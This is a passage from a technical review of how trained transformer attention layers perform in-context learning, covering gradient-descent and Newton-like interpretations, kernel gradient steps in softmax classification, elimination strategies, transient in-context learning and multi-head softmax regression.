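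The evidence for GD++ is weaker than that for the single step. Matching the five-layer model required tuning a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in total. When von Oswald and colleagues averaged the model's weights with those of the construction, the loss increased, although the same test had succeeded for one layer. The model's predictions match those of GD++, but its weights may compute them in another way.

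Ahn and colleagues developed the theory for linear attention, which Cheng and colleagues later generalised. Ahn and colleagues prove that the training loss of a stack with any number of layers has points with arbitrarily small gradient at which each layer takes a preconditioned gradient step. If the layers may also change the inputs and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the algorithm is GD++. In experiments with three layers, the matrices approached the predicted form and the loss approached zero, so these points may be global minima. The learned step sizes increased with depth, which makes sense if earlier layers have already evened out the inputs. They also show that the loss can have several critical points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach.

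### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Deeper models with softmax attention improve even faster on linear regression. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on contexts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. To see what each layer had computed, they froze the model and trained a new output layer on every intermediate state. For each layer, they looked for the number of iterations at which a known algorithm's errors were most similar to the layer's.

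The best match was Iterative Newton, a method that uses the curvature of the loss. It estimates the inverse of S = XXᵀ by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

In one dimension, the relative error of the estimate is e = 1 − SM, and each Newton iteration replaces e with e². Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed factor. Starting from an error of 0.9, five Newton iterations reduce it to 0.03, while five gradient steps with a factor of 0.9 reduce it to 0.53. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer of the trained transformer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and matching the progress of some single layers took hundreds of steps.

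Fu and colleagues also used inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions. They chose new random directions for every context, so no fixed preconditioner can correct for the uneven variance. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it had on inputs that varied equally in all directions.

These results rule out the simplest account, that each of the model's 12 layers takes one plain gradient step, but they don't establish that the model runs Newton's method. BFGS, another algorithm that uses curvature, matched the layers in a similar way, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates "some second-order method". They prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, but their proof uses ReLU attention without a causal mask, while the trained model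 used softmax attention with a causal mask.

Newton's method and gradient descent are less distinct in this setting than they first appeared. In a note added to a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Iterative Newton and reach second-order rates. The formula for GD++ makes this plausible. After ℓ plain gradient steps, the prediction contains powers of S up to about ℓ. Each GD++ transformation replaces S with S(I − γS)², which triples the highest power, so the highest power grows exponentially with depth, as it does in Newton's method.

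Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison for nonlinear regression. They trained GPT-2-style models on labels from Gaussian processes and read out predictions at each layer. With depth, the models' errors and the weights they implicitly gave to the context labels both approached those of exact kernel ridge regression. Untrained models showed no such trend. The match was closer when the regression used the kernel that had generated the labels than when it used a different one. The researchers also compared the layers with the iterations of five standard solvers, and later layers generally matched later iterations. All five solvers fitted the last layers about equally well because they converge to the same answer. Only the intermediate layers can therefore help to identify the algorithm, and a GPT-2 model's feedforward layers and multiple heads give it many ways to compute that answer.

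### Causal attention and next-token prediction

Language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This breaks the induction at the start of this section, because the errors in the context tokens no longer all come from the same function. The number of examples used to fit the function grows from very few for early tokens to many for later ones.

Sander and Peyré (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, work out what repeated steps do in this case. Their sequences follow a rule x_{t+1} = f(x_t), where f is different for each sequence and the model has to infer it. A first layer joins each token to its predecessor. Each token also carries a guess u_t of the next vector, and every further layer updates it by

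u_t ← u_t − r [Σ_{s≤t} A_ts u_s − Σ_{s<t} A_ts x_{s+1}]

Here A_ts is either k(x_t, x_s) or the softmax weight, and one attention head computes each sum. Sander and Peyré call this causal kernel descent. The second sum stops before t because the model has to predict x_{t+1}.

The matrix A has only zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. With vectors of length one, exponential attention converges for r < 2/k(x₁, x₁), and this bound doesn't shrink as the sequence grows. For softmax attention the bound is again 2. At r = 1/k(x₁, x₁), exponential attention reaches its limit exactly after t layers. This may not help much in practice, because errors can grow before they disappear. In a sequence of ten almost identical tokens, an error at the first token can cause an error 56 times as large at the tenth after four layers.

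The two kinds of attention also have the same limit here, unlike in the earlier case, because the bracket is zero for every t at the limit, and dividing a sum by a positive denominator doesn't change whether it is zero. The shared limit equals the prediction of a learner that goes through the sequence once and, after each new pair, makes the smallest change to its function that fits that pair exactly. This learner uses the Kaczmarz algorithm (1937), not kernel regression on all the earlier pairs. A later correction can spoil the fit to earlier pairs, so it isn't obvious that the predictions become accurate on long sequences.

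Sander and Peyré prove that stacked layers perform repeated steps when f is a rotation or reflection and the kernel is either the dot product or exponential, and when the sequence is periodic and the kernel is exponential. The predictions also converged in an experiment with a nonlinear f in four dimensions. None of the sequences contained noise, and an algorithm that fits each new pair exactly would probably handle noise badly.

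Finally, they took a six-layer softmax model with the constructed weights and trained it further on sequences of 100 tokens generated by random rotations and reflections. This training greatly reduced the model's error. After about 20 tokens of a sequence, the trained model was also more accurate than the infinitely deep version of the construction, so getting closer to the limit of causal kernel descent can't fully explain the improvement.

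## What does one softmax layer learn when trained to classify?

When trained to classify points on a sphere, a single softmax layer usually learns the kernel gradient step with a context-adaptive learning rate. Dragutinović and colleagues trained such layers from small random weights and compared them with the formula for this step. Some layers learned a different rule, and in one variant of the experiment the step appeared early in training but later faded.

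### The task and the model

For every context, they draw C class vectors at random from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each point on the sphere belongs to the class of the nearest class vector, so the vectors divide the sphere into C regions. The layer receives n/C labelled points from each region and a query point from a region chosen at random, but not the class vectors. Most of the experiments use C = 5 and n = 100, with d equal to 2, 3, 5 or 10.

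Every class has the same number of points, so the layer gains nothing by guessing the most common label. This also makes the points denser in smaller regions. Suppose d = 2 and the class vectors lie at 0°, 30°, 60°, 150° and 250°. The region around 30° spans 30 degrees and the one around 250° spans 105 degrees. Both contain 20 points, so the first is 3.5 times as dense.

The model is one attention head followed by the output softmax. It takes joined input–label tokens and has no feedforward network, layer normalization or positional encoding. Training minimized cross-entropy on batches of 2,048 new contexts, so the model could not rely on memorizing them. The linear layers trained for 200,000 batches and the softmax layers for 2 million, or about four billion contexts.

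### Does the trained layer match the step?

The idealised softmax step has two free parameters, c_σ and c_η. The first sets the kernel width through σ² = √(d + C)/c_σ. The second multiplies the labels and is the constant η₀ in the earlier formula for the adaptive rate. Dragutinović and colleagues tried 100 values of each and kept the pair with the lowest loss on 10,000 contexts. Agreement between the step and the trained layer is more informative because they fitted the step to the task rather than to the layer.

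On 512 contexts, they plotted the softmax layer's loss against the loss of the gradient descent step. They did the same for the probability of the correct class and for the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If the layer computes the step, all the points lie on the diagonal. During training, they also measured the distance between the two predictions and between their derivatives with respect to the query point. Comparing the derivatives shows whether both predictions would change in the same way if the query moved slightly.

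At d = 5, the layer and the step had almost equal loss, probability and entropy on individual contexts, and their derivatives agreed closely. At d = 2, only the predictions could be compared, because the attention was so concentrated that the derivatives were numerically unstable. At d = 10, they differed slightly. Linear attention matched an ordinary gradient step in all four dimensions.

### Reading the two numbers off the weights

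The construction also predicts that, after training, W_QᵀW_K should be c_σ times the identity in the input block and W_O W_V should be c_η times the identity in the label block, with zeros elsewhere. For d = 3, the trained products resembled this pattern, so Dragutinović and colleagues averaged the diagonal of the input block of W_QᵀW_K to obtain c_σ.

The label block needs a correction before c_η can be computed from it. Column c of the block is what a context point of class c adds to the class scores. Adding the same number to every entry in a column raises all the scores equally, and the output softmax cancels this, so training need not keep the off-diagonal entries at zero. Shifting each column so that its off-diagonal entries average zero removes this arbitrary offset, and c_η is then the average of the diagonal entries.

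The results for d = 3 were c_σ = 31.07 and c_η = 7.15, and with these values the formula closely reproduced the trained layer's predictions. With c_σ = 25 and c_η = 5, the formula's predictions were far from the layer's, so the match depends on getting both numbers about right.

c_σ = 31.07 means σ² = 0.091, so the Gaussian similarity of two points falls to one half when they are about 20 degrees apart. With c_η = 7.15, no class can get a probability above 0.997.

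In most runs, both numbers jumped early in training, as the matrices took on the constructed form, and then changed more gradually. In higher dimensions, c_σ ended lower and c_η higher. A narrow kernel works on a circle with 100 points because every query has close neighbours. In ten dimensions, most context points are nearly at right angles to the query, so the layer needs a wider kernel to include enough of them and a larger multiplier to turn small differences between classes into confident predictions.

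### Kernel width or adaptive rate?

Softmax attention has two possible advantages over linear attention on this task, the adjustable kernel width and the context-adaptive learning rate. To separate them, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models in two dimensions:

| Model | Kernel width | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | Fixed |
| Softmax attention with σ² = 1 | Fixed | Context-adaptive |
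| Kernel gradient step | Fitted by search | Fixed |
| Softmax attention | Learned | Context-adaptive |

The fitted kernel step had almost the same accuracy as full softmax attention at every context length, but a higher loss. The fixed-width softmax layer did poorly, so an adaptive rate helps little when the kernel has the wrong shape.

The near-equal accuracy follows partly from algebra. The softmax denominator can't change which class scores highest, so a kernel step and a softmax layer of the same width have identical accuracy. In the experiment, the two best widths were close enough that the accuracies were still nearly equal.

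The poor result at σ² = 1 also has a simple explanation. On a circle, the exponential kernel with this width is

exp(cos Δ) = 1.27 + 1.13 cos Δ + 0.27 cos 2Δ + 0.04 cos 3Δ + …

where Δ is the angle between the two points. The constant adds the same amount to every class's score, because all classes have the same number of points, so it cancels. The largest remaining term is the dot product, cos Δ. A softmax layer with this width is therefore not very different from linear attention, apart from its adaptive rate.

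Linear attention scores a class by the dot product of the query with the sum of that class's inputs, so it reduces 20 points to a single vector. To see the effect, Dragutinović and colleagues fixed one context on a circle and moved the query all the way around it. The linear layer performed poorly on two classes that occupied small, dense regions. It could misclassify a query that coincided with a context point, because the many nearby points with a different label outweighed the exact match.

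### Crowded and sparse regions

The kernel step and softmax attention differ in loss because the kernel step must use the same learning rate for every query. Suppose one query has a total similarity of 10 to the context, all of it to class A. Another lies in a crowded region and has a total similarity of 40, with 24 to class A and 16 to class B. With c_η = 7, softmax attention gives class A a probability of 0.996 for the first query and 0.77 for the second. A kernel step with η = 0.7 gives 0.996 for both, even though two fifths of the second query's similarity is to class B. Lowering η to 0.15 reduces the second probability to 0.72, but it also reduces the first to 0.53.

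Dragutinović and colleagues tested this directly with C = 5, n = 100 and d = 2. From 10,000 contexts, they kept the 3,996 most lopsided, those whose average input had a length of at least 0.3. In each, they counted the context points within about 73 degrees of each of 50 evenly spaced positions on the circle. They placed one query at the position with the most neighbours and another at the position with the fewest.

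The learning rate that gave the lowest loss differed between the two groups of queries, and the best single rate fell between the two. With one value of c_η fitted to both groups, the adaptive formula produced a higher average rate for the group whose best rate was higher. The loss was also lower in the sparse regions, which confirms that the queries there are easier.

This experiment uses extreme positions in uneven contexts, so it exaggerates the effect for an ordinary query. The result also depends on the classes being equal in size, which makes crowding in a region a sign that several classes meet there.

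### Elimination

In a minority of runs, the softmax layer learned to attend to the context points farthest from the query and subtract their labels. Dragutinović and colleagues call this elimination, and the usual behaviour selection. They trained with 20 random seeds while varying the number of classes, the dimension and the context length. Selection was especially common in the default settings, and elimination appeared more often when there were few classes.

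In terms of the construction, elimination corresponds to negative values of both c_σ and c_η. Leaving out the softmax denominator, the weight on a context point is

w(x, x_i) = −exp(−β x·x_i)

with β > 0. This can't be a kernel, because a kernel satisfies k(x, x) = φ(x)·φ(x) ≥ 0, while w(x, x) = −exp(−β) is negative for inputs of length one.

Balanced classes offer a possible way round this. They cancel any constant b added to every weight, so perhaps b − exp(−β x·x_i) is a kernel for a large enough b. With t = x·x_i, its power series is

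(b − 1) + βt − β²t²/2 + β³t³/6 − …

The constant changes only the first term, and the quadratic term stays negative. To confirm that this rules out a kernel, take four points on a circle at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with α = 1, −1, 1 and −1. In the double sum that defines positive semidefiniteness, each point contributes

2 − exp(β) − exp(−β)

which is negative for every β > 0. At β = 1, the four contributions add up to −4.3. The constant b has no effect because the four numbers α_i sum to zero. This would still be true if b were different for each query, and a positive learning rate that varies with the query would only rescale the four negative contributions. No positive semidefinite kernel on the original inputs therefore reproduces elimination, with or without an adaptive rate.

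One kernel gradient step does reproduce elimination, though, if we move each context point x_i to the opposite side of the sphere and change its label from "class A" to "any class except A". Moving the point accounts for the factor exp(−β x·x_i), which is the exponential kernel between x and −x_i. Changing the label accounts for the subtraction, because subtracting weight from class A has the same effect on the probabilities as adding that weight to every other class.

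The altered context also explains why elimination is more common with few classes. With two classes, the points equally far from both class vectors form a boundary through the centre of the sphere. The point opposite a class A point therefore always belongs to class B, so every altered label is correct and elimination works as well as selection. With more classes, the altered labels carry less information. In the five-class example above, the point opposite a query at 30° lies at 210°, in the class region around 250°. With a narrow kernel, elimination rules out that class and leaves four.

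Training may start towards elimination because the two strategies are almost the same while the weights are small. To first order, exp(βt) is 1 + βt and −exp(−βt) is −1 + βt, so they differ by a constant, which cancels when the classes are balanced. At that stage the loss depends only on the product of c_σ and c_η. That product can become positive with both numbers positive or both negative, and the random initial weights could decide which. This account is plausible, but Dragutinović and colleagues leave the conditions for elimination to future work.

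A related strategy appeared earlier in two-layer transformers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), each context contained two labeled images, and the network had to copy the label of the image that matched the query. When the researchers forced one head to attend only to the wrong label throughout training, the network still learned the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Such "anti-induction" heads sometimes emerged without forcing when the whole task had only two possible labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that training doesn't find this strategy with more labels because an imperfect version of it is then less reliable. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that GPT-2 Small also has heads that subtract, but these find an earlier match and lower the prediction of the token that followed it, whereas elimination attends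 to the points that match least.

### Parameters that keep growing

At d = 10, training had not converged. In the search over the formula, the loss was lowest at a c_η of about 8,000, near the top of the search range, 10,000. In the trained layers, c_η was still changing after 6 million batches at all four training learning rates, though at the higher rates its growth flattened earlier and at a smaller value. The loss and accuracy curves looked flat even while c_η was changing, and Dragutinović and colleagues warn that such curves can hide continuing changes in a model.

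A wide kernel would explain such a large c_η. When β = 1/σ² is small, the share of attention that goes to class c, out of five, is approximately

(1/5)[1 + β x·(x̄_c − x̄)]

where x̄_c is the average input of class c and x̄ is the average of all the context inputs. Multiplying by c_η and dropping the terms that all classes share leaves (c_η β/5) x·x̄_c. The predictions then depend only on the product c_η β, so doubling c_η and halving β hardly changes the loss. Training can drift along this valley for a very long time. The expression x·x̄_c is also what linear attention computes, up to a factor, so the layer may be moving towards linear attention as it drifts.

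Theory for a related task contains the same kind of valley. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, study a softmax head that classifies inputs from two Gaussian clusters of the same shape, in the limit of an infinitely long context. The head's output for a query x reduces to

w·x + b + r·sigmoid(s₀ + s·x)

where w, b, r and s depend on the attention matrices and s₀ on the class proportions. Since the best classifier here is linear, the head doesn't need the sigmoid term. But if r grows without limit, s shrinks like 1/r, and w and b compensate, the predictions also approach the best ones. The loss can therefore approach its minimum while the parameters go to infinity. Gabet and colleagues caution that the existence of such a path doesn't prove that training follows it.

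Parameters can also diverge in the other direction, towards a narrower focus. In Le, Lok and colleagues (2026), *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, the context consists of random numbers between 0 and 1, labelled 1 if they are at or below an unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. A softmax head with two trainable numbers must estimate the threshold. One number controls how much attention goes to positive labels, and the other how much goes to large inputs. A very sharp head would therefore return the largest positively labelled input, which is a good estimate. Le and colleagues prove that training, after a suitable start and with unlimited data, first balances the two numbers and then increases both. The attention scale grows as the fourth root of training time, so doubling it takes about 16 times as long. The estimate converges to the threshold while both numbers keep growing.

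At d = 10, by contrast, the trained layer's predictions still differed slightly from the fitted step's. Slow parameter growth along a flat valley may therefore not be the only reason training was incomplete.

### The kernel step can fade

Since every context in the main experiments has new class vectors, the layer has to use the context. To make in-weights learning possible as an alternative, Dragutinović and colleagues drew m sets of class vectors in advance, used these to label all the training contexts, and added a two-layer feedforward network after the attention. Each context had only 30 points, in three dimensions and with five classes. They measured in-context learning by testing the model on contexts with new class vectors.

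The outcome depended on m. With m = 2, the model performed badly on new class vectors from the start. With m = 4, 8 and 16, its performance on them improved and then declined. With m = 512 or 2,048, in-context learning was much more persistent. In a longer run with m = 16, accuracy on the 16 training sets kept improving while accuracy on new class vectors fell from its peak.

The weights changed too. At the peak, the attention matrices resembled the kernel construction with some added noise, so the model was probably using the kernel step. By the end of training, they no longer did. Dragutinović and colleagues could not work out what had replaced the kernel step, partly because the feedforward network can transform the attention layer's output.

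The final model must still use the context, although Dragutinović and colleagues describe the change as a switch to in-weights learning. A point usually has different labels in different sets, so the model has to determine which of the 16 sets applies. The natural strategy is to identify the set from the context and then label the point using a stored division of the sphere.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) first reported the general pattern, in which in-context learning emerges and then declines while the training loss keeps falling. The paper trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters with fixed labels, so the models could either copy a label from the context or memorize it. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped training before in-context learning peaked. A penalty on large weights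 seemed to prevent the decline, and more character classes slowed it, as more sets of class vectors did in the sphere experiment. The sphere experiment also suggests which algorithm may have been fading in these transformers.

There are two competing explanations for the decline. One concerns circuits, the groups of heads that carry out a strategy together. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer transformers and found that the final strategy was a hybrid. The model recalled the query's label from its weights, but it needed that label to appear somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong image. When the hybrid took over, the second-layer heads barely changed, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own. In-context learning and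 the hybrid therefore compete for the first layer and share the second. Singh and colleagues argue that in-context learning could emerge quickly only because the slower hybrid was forming at the same time. Their networks depend on two layers of attention, so this account can't apply unchanged to the single layer in the sphere experiment.

The other explanation does not involve circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) replaced the transformer with kernel regression, using a kernel that compares entire contexts, and trained it to do linear regression in context. All training contexts came from a fixed list of tasks, 16 in the main example. The best predictor for this data averages the 16 tasks' answers, weighting each task by how well it fits the context. As the number of training contexts grew, kernel regression first learned the simpler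 polynomial terms of this predictor. Up to degree three, these terms approximate ridge regression, which also works on new tasks. It then learned the higher-degree terms, which moved its predictions towards those of the 16 training tasks and raised the error on new tasks.

On this view, a model generalizes to new tasks because it has not yet finished fitting the training tasks. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by changing the list of tasks so that its higher-order statistics matched those of a Gaussian distribution, while keeping the number of tasks the same. This substantially delayed memorization. The same reasoning could apply to the sphere experiment, since the best predictor there also has to choose among m stored divisions, but nobody seems to have tested it on that task.

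### One layer and one family of tasks

The sphere experiments support the claim that training can produce the kernel gradient step, at least for one layer on one kind of task. However, the task is unchanged by rotating or reflecting all the inputs, or by renumbering the classes, and a layer that respects these symmetries has only two free parameters, c_σ and c_η. Its scores can depend only on c_σ(x·x_i), and the labels can enter the output only through c_η, apart from constants that cancel. The layer selects when both parameters are positive and eliminates when both are negative. A trained layer could still break the symmetries, so the match was worth checking, but training did not arrive at gradient descent from a wide range of possible algorithms.

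The advantage of softmax over linear attention also depends on the task. When Boursier and Boyer trained single layers on linear regression with Gaussian inputs, linear attention consistently did better, although the gap narrowed as the context grew. For the two Gaussian clusters, Gabet and colleagues prove that one softmax head can represent the best linear classifier, and that gradient descent in the limit of very small steps converges to it from certain starting points. They also study removing noise from samples of a Gaussian mixture, where the right correction depends on the sample's cluster. Two softmax heads can reach the lowest possible error on this task, while no number of linear heads comes close to it.

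No independent group appears to have repeated the sphere experiments. *Transformers May Learn to Classify In-Context by Context-Adaptive Kernel Gradient Descent*, listed at ICML 2025, has nearly the same abstract as the original paper and is evidently an earlier or shorter version of it.

The closest follow-up is Zhang and Cao's work on a softmax layer that learned normalized gradient descent. They prove that the training loss has a unique minimum and that training converges to it exponentially fast, a much stronger guarantee than a close match in a finite set of runs. Applying the trained layer repeatedly gives a classifier whose error falls roughly in proportion to d/n. But they train their layer to imitate the result of a gradient step, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues train theirs only on the correct labels. There is still no proof that a softmax layer trained only on labels to classify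 points on a sphere learns the kernel step.

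## What do softmax layers learn on regression tasks?

On regression tasks, a trained softmax layer can act as a nearest-neighbour rule, a local average or a linear gradient step, depending mainly on its kernel width σ. Its scores are β(x·x_i), where β = 1/σ². A large β restricts the prediction to close neighbours, while a small β bases it on the whole context.

### Choosing a kernel width

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, studied a single softmax head that predicts the value of an unknown function from noisy examples. They fixed the output multiplier η₀ at 1, which makes the head a Nadaraya–Watson estimator and leaves only the matrix in the scores to be learned in pretraining. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the best matrix is β times the identity, and pretraining amounts to fitting one kernel width for a family of tasks.

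The best width balances two errors. Let L be the steepness of the functions, meaning the largest change in value per unit of distance (their Lipschitz constant), and let v be the variance of the label noise. Most of the weight goes to context points within a distance of about 1/√β. Averaging over this window misses the right value by at most about L/√β, because the function changes across the window. The window holds roughly n/β^{d/2} points, so averaging reduces the noise variance to about vβ^{d/2}/n. The total squared error is then at most about

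L²/β + vβ^{d/2}/n

which is smallest when β is proportional to (nL²/v)^{2/(d+2)}. Steeper functions and longer contexts call for a narrower kernel, and noisier labels call for a wider one. In five dimensions, a context 100 times longer raises the best β by a factor of 3.7, which roughly halves the radius of the window.

This argument replaces the softmax weights with a uniform average over the window. For real softmax weights, Collins and colleagues prove looser bounds. If the functions are flat or linear on either side of a kink, the best β lies between (nL²/v)^(1/(d+2)) and (nL²/v)^(2/(d+2)), up to constants. These bounds confirm the direction of each effect but do not determine the exact exponent.

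They also trained such heads in five dimensions, on functions with a kink and on cosine waves. The learned score matrix grew larger for steeper functions. During training, it grew more slowly when the labels were noisier and faster when the context was longer.

Another experiment trained heads on one family of functions and tested them on others. When the linear functions, kinked functions and cosines were equally steep, heads trained on any one family did about equally well on all three. But on test cosines of steepness 1, heads trained on cosines of steepness 0.1 or 10 did much worse than a head trained on linear functions of steepness 1. The heads apparently learned little about the functions beyond how fast they change.

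Steepness can also differ between directions. Suppose the labels are linear functions of only a few hidden coordinates. Collins and colleagues prove that the best score matrix then ignores the other coordinates, so the head measures similarity only along those that affect the label. The theorem holds only when the labels are noiseless or the context has just two examples.

### Why linear attention cannot adapt

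Linear attention has no kernel width to adjust, because rescaling its scores multiplies all the weights by the same number. Collins and colleagues prove that linear attention's expected squared error on the kinked functions is at least of order L², for any score matrix and any number of examples.

Linear attention's prediction changes sign when the query moves from x to −x, so it can't represent any part of a function that is the same at both points. This puts a lower bound on its mean squared error on the kinked functions. Their random offset, drawn uniformly from −L to L, is the same at both points and adds its variance, L²/3, to the bound. The kink adds another L²/(6d).

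Most of this failure therefore comes from the missing offset rather than the missing kernel width. Adding a constant 1 to each token would let linear attention represent an offset, and in five dimensions the lower bound from the symmetry argument would fall from 0.37L² to about 0.01L², the part of the kink that no linear function with an offset can fit. The theorem shows that softmax attention can do something that linear attention can't, but the 0.37L² bound overstates the benefit of an adjustable width.

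### The narrow limit

As β grows, the head approaches the nearest-neighbour rule described earlier, which is the best choice if distant labels carry no information. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) studies training in such a case. The target is the label of the context point most similar to the query, and the labels of different points are uncorrelated. If every label is 1 or −1 and the head gives weight p_i to point i, the expected squared error is

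(1 − p_*)² + Σ_{i≠*} p_i²

where p_* is the weight on the nearest point. The error reaches zero only at p_* = 1, so no finite β is best and the scores have to keep growing.

Approaching this limit can require very large scores. If the two nearest points lie at angles of 2° and 4° from the query, their dot products with it differ by only 0.0018. Giving the nearer one 99% of their combined weight requires a β of about 2,500, or σ = 0.02.

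The narrow limit gives one nearest neighbour but not a vote among several. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that no finite weights make a single pass through one softmax layer correct on every context in the class it considers. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose four context points have labels A, B, B and A, from nearest to farthest, and their scores are evenly spaced. Three-nearest-neighbour voting picks B. The softmax weights are proportional to 1, q, q² and q³ for some q below 1, and A's total exceeds B's by

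(1 + q³) − (q + q²) = (1 − q)²(1 + q)

This is positive for every q, so the head picks A at every kernel width. A narrow kernel gives the nearest point too much influence, and a wide one lets the fourth point affect the result.

A more practical reason to avoid the narrow limit is that a nearest-neighbour rule copies one noisy label, so the noise in its prediction doesn't shrink as the context grows.

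### The wide limit

When all the scores are small, softmax attention reduces to a linear rule. Write s_i for the score of context point i and s̄ for the average score. Since exp(s_i) is close to 1 + s_i, the softmax weight on point i is approximately

(1 + s_i)/(n(1 + s̄)) ≈ (1 + s_i − s̄)/n

With s_i = β(x·x_i), the output of a head with multiplier η₀ is therefore

η₀ȳ + (η₀β/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·x

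where ȳ is the mean label and x̄ the mean input. The second term is one step of linear gradient descent from zero on centred inputs, with learning rate η₀β when the loss is averaged over the context. Only the mean-label term separates the head from that step.

This term is a nuisance if the labels are linear functions without an offset. To keep the same learning rate with a smaller β, the head needs a larger η₀, which also magnifies the mean label. On the classification task of the previous section, the mean label was the same for every class and cancelled in the output softmax. A regression output has nothing to cancel it, but a second head with the opposite signs can. The heads' weights are (1 + s_i − s̄)/n and (1 − s_i + s̄)/n, and subtracting one output from the other leaves

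(2η₀β/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·x

Take the three points on the circle at 0°, 60° and 180°, with labels 11, 10 and 9 and a query at 20°. With η₀ = 1, the two heads give:

| Head | Weights on 0°, 60°, 180° | Output |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.356, 0.350, 0.295 | 10.061 |
| β = −0.1 | 0.310, 0.316, 0.374 | 9.936 |

Each output is almost entirely the mean label. Their difference is 0.125, which matches the linear formula to three decimal places. Adding a constant to every label would not change this difference, so a pair with exactly opposite multipliers can't represent an offset. If the multipliers summed to 1 instead of 0, the pair would return the mean label plus the centred step.

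In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues proposed this cancellation to explain an experimental result. On their linear regression task, a single softmax head could not match one gradient step, even after they tuned the training learning rate and the initial weights. Adding a second head greatly reduced the gap but did not close it. In the trained two-head layer, the unwanted off-diagonal entries of the two score matrices almost cancelled once each matrix was scaled by its head's output multiplier. Their derivation treats the two softmax denominators as equal and therefore gives the ordinary gradient step. Keeping the denominators gives a step on centred inputs instead.

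### What one head settles for

Suppose the inputs are standard normal in d dimensions and the labels are linear functions of the inputs, with variance 1, plus noise. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best single head has β = 1/√d when the context is long. This value is a compromise that follows from an approximate loss formula in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025).

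On average over contexts, the head predicts c = η₀β times the correct value. The prediction also varies from context to context, with variance

(1 + v) · (c²/n) · exp(dβ²)/β²

Expanding the last factor gives 1/β² + d + d²β²/2 + …. The 1/β² comes from the mean label, which a wide kernel magnifies. The d comes from the linear step, and the remaining terms come from the curvature of the exponential, which a narrow kernel increases and which is unnecessary for a linear task. The factor is smallest at β² = 1/d, where it equals e·d, or about 2.7d. With two opposite heads, it approaches d as β goes to zero.

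With five dimensions, 40 examples and v = 0.1, the formula gives a lowest error, above the unavoidable noise, of 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for two. He and colleagues describe this as the difference between a nonparametric and a parametric predictor, and say the second head improves the statistical rate. Their formulas support a more modest claim, that both errors fall in proportion to d/n for long contexts and one head has about 2.7 times the error of two. Even the single head's prediction becomes linear in the query as the context grows, because the inputs are normally distributed.

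### What training finds with several heads

Chen and colleagues prove that training reaches the single-head compromise even when a layer has many heads. In their setting, each label has several components, and each component depends on its own group of input directions. The loss first falls slowly while, for each component, one head gains a lead over the others. The loss then drops suddenly, and finally each leading head converges to the best single-head solution for its component, with the other heads contributing almost nothing to that component.

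This result depends on starting all heads with small positive parameters. In the approximate training equations, each parameter grows or shrinks in proportion to its current value, so no head can change sign and opposite pairs never form.

He et al. started from ordinary random weights and did find opposite pairs. They trained layers with one, two and four heads on linear functions of five inputs, with 40 examples per context. In every active head, the score matrix became a multiple of the identity and the output depended only on the labels, as in the constructions described earlier.

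| Layer | β | η₀ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | 0.127 and −0.127 | 3.50 and −3.50 |

The four-head layer learned nearly the same predictor as the two-head layer. Two of its heads together acted as the negative head, one acted as the positive head, and the fourth shrank to zero.

The two-head layer's learning rate is 2 × 0.127 × 3.50 = 0.89, close to the theory's prediction of 1/(1 + (1 + v)d/n) = 0.88. The prediction errors of the two-head and four-head layers also closely matched those of a linear gradient step at every context length tested. He and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large n and d and with noisy labels, the error of the centred step stays within a constant factor of the best possible. Their bound on this factor is about 2.1 for the d, n and v used here.

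Opposite pairs emerge because of the shape of the loss near zero. When the parameters are small, η₀ and β each move in the direction of the other, so the two numbers in each head take the same sign. The mean-label term penalises the squared sum of all the η₀, which pushes that sum towards zero. Both can happen only if some heads have two positive numbers and others have two negative ones. The negative heads use the elimination strategy from the classification experiments. In those experiments a single head used either selection or elimination, but here the model combines them.

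The approximate loss is lowest in the limit where β goes to zero and η₀ goes to infinity. The loss valley leading there is flat, like the one described for ten-dimensional classification, so training slows down and the final β depends on details such as the training learning rate and the number of steps.

The two-head layer makes nearly linear predictions, but its softmax denominators are still useful because they automatically divide by the number of examples. Layers trained on 40 examples kept improving when He and colleagues tested them on up to 100. The error of linear attention, whose learning rate is fixed, started to rise beyond 40.

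### Attention scores and Gaussian kernels on a sphere

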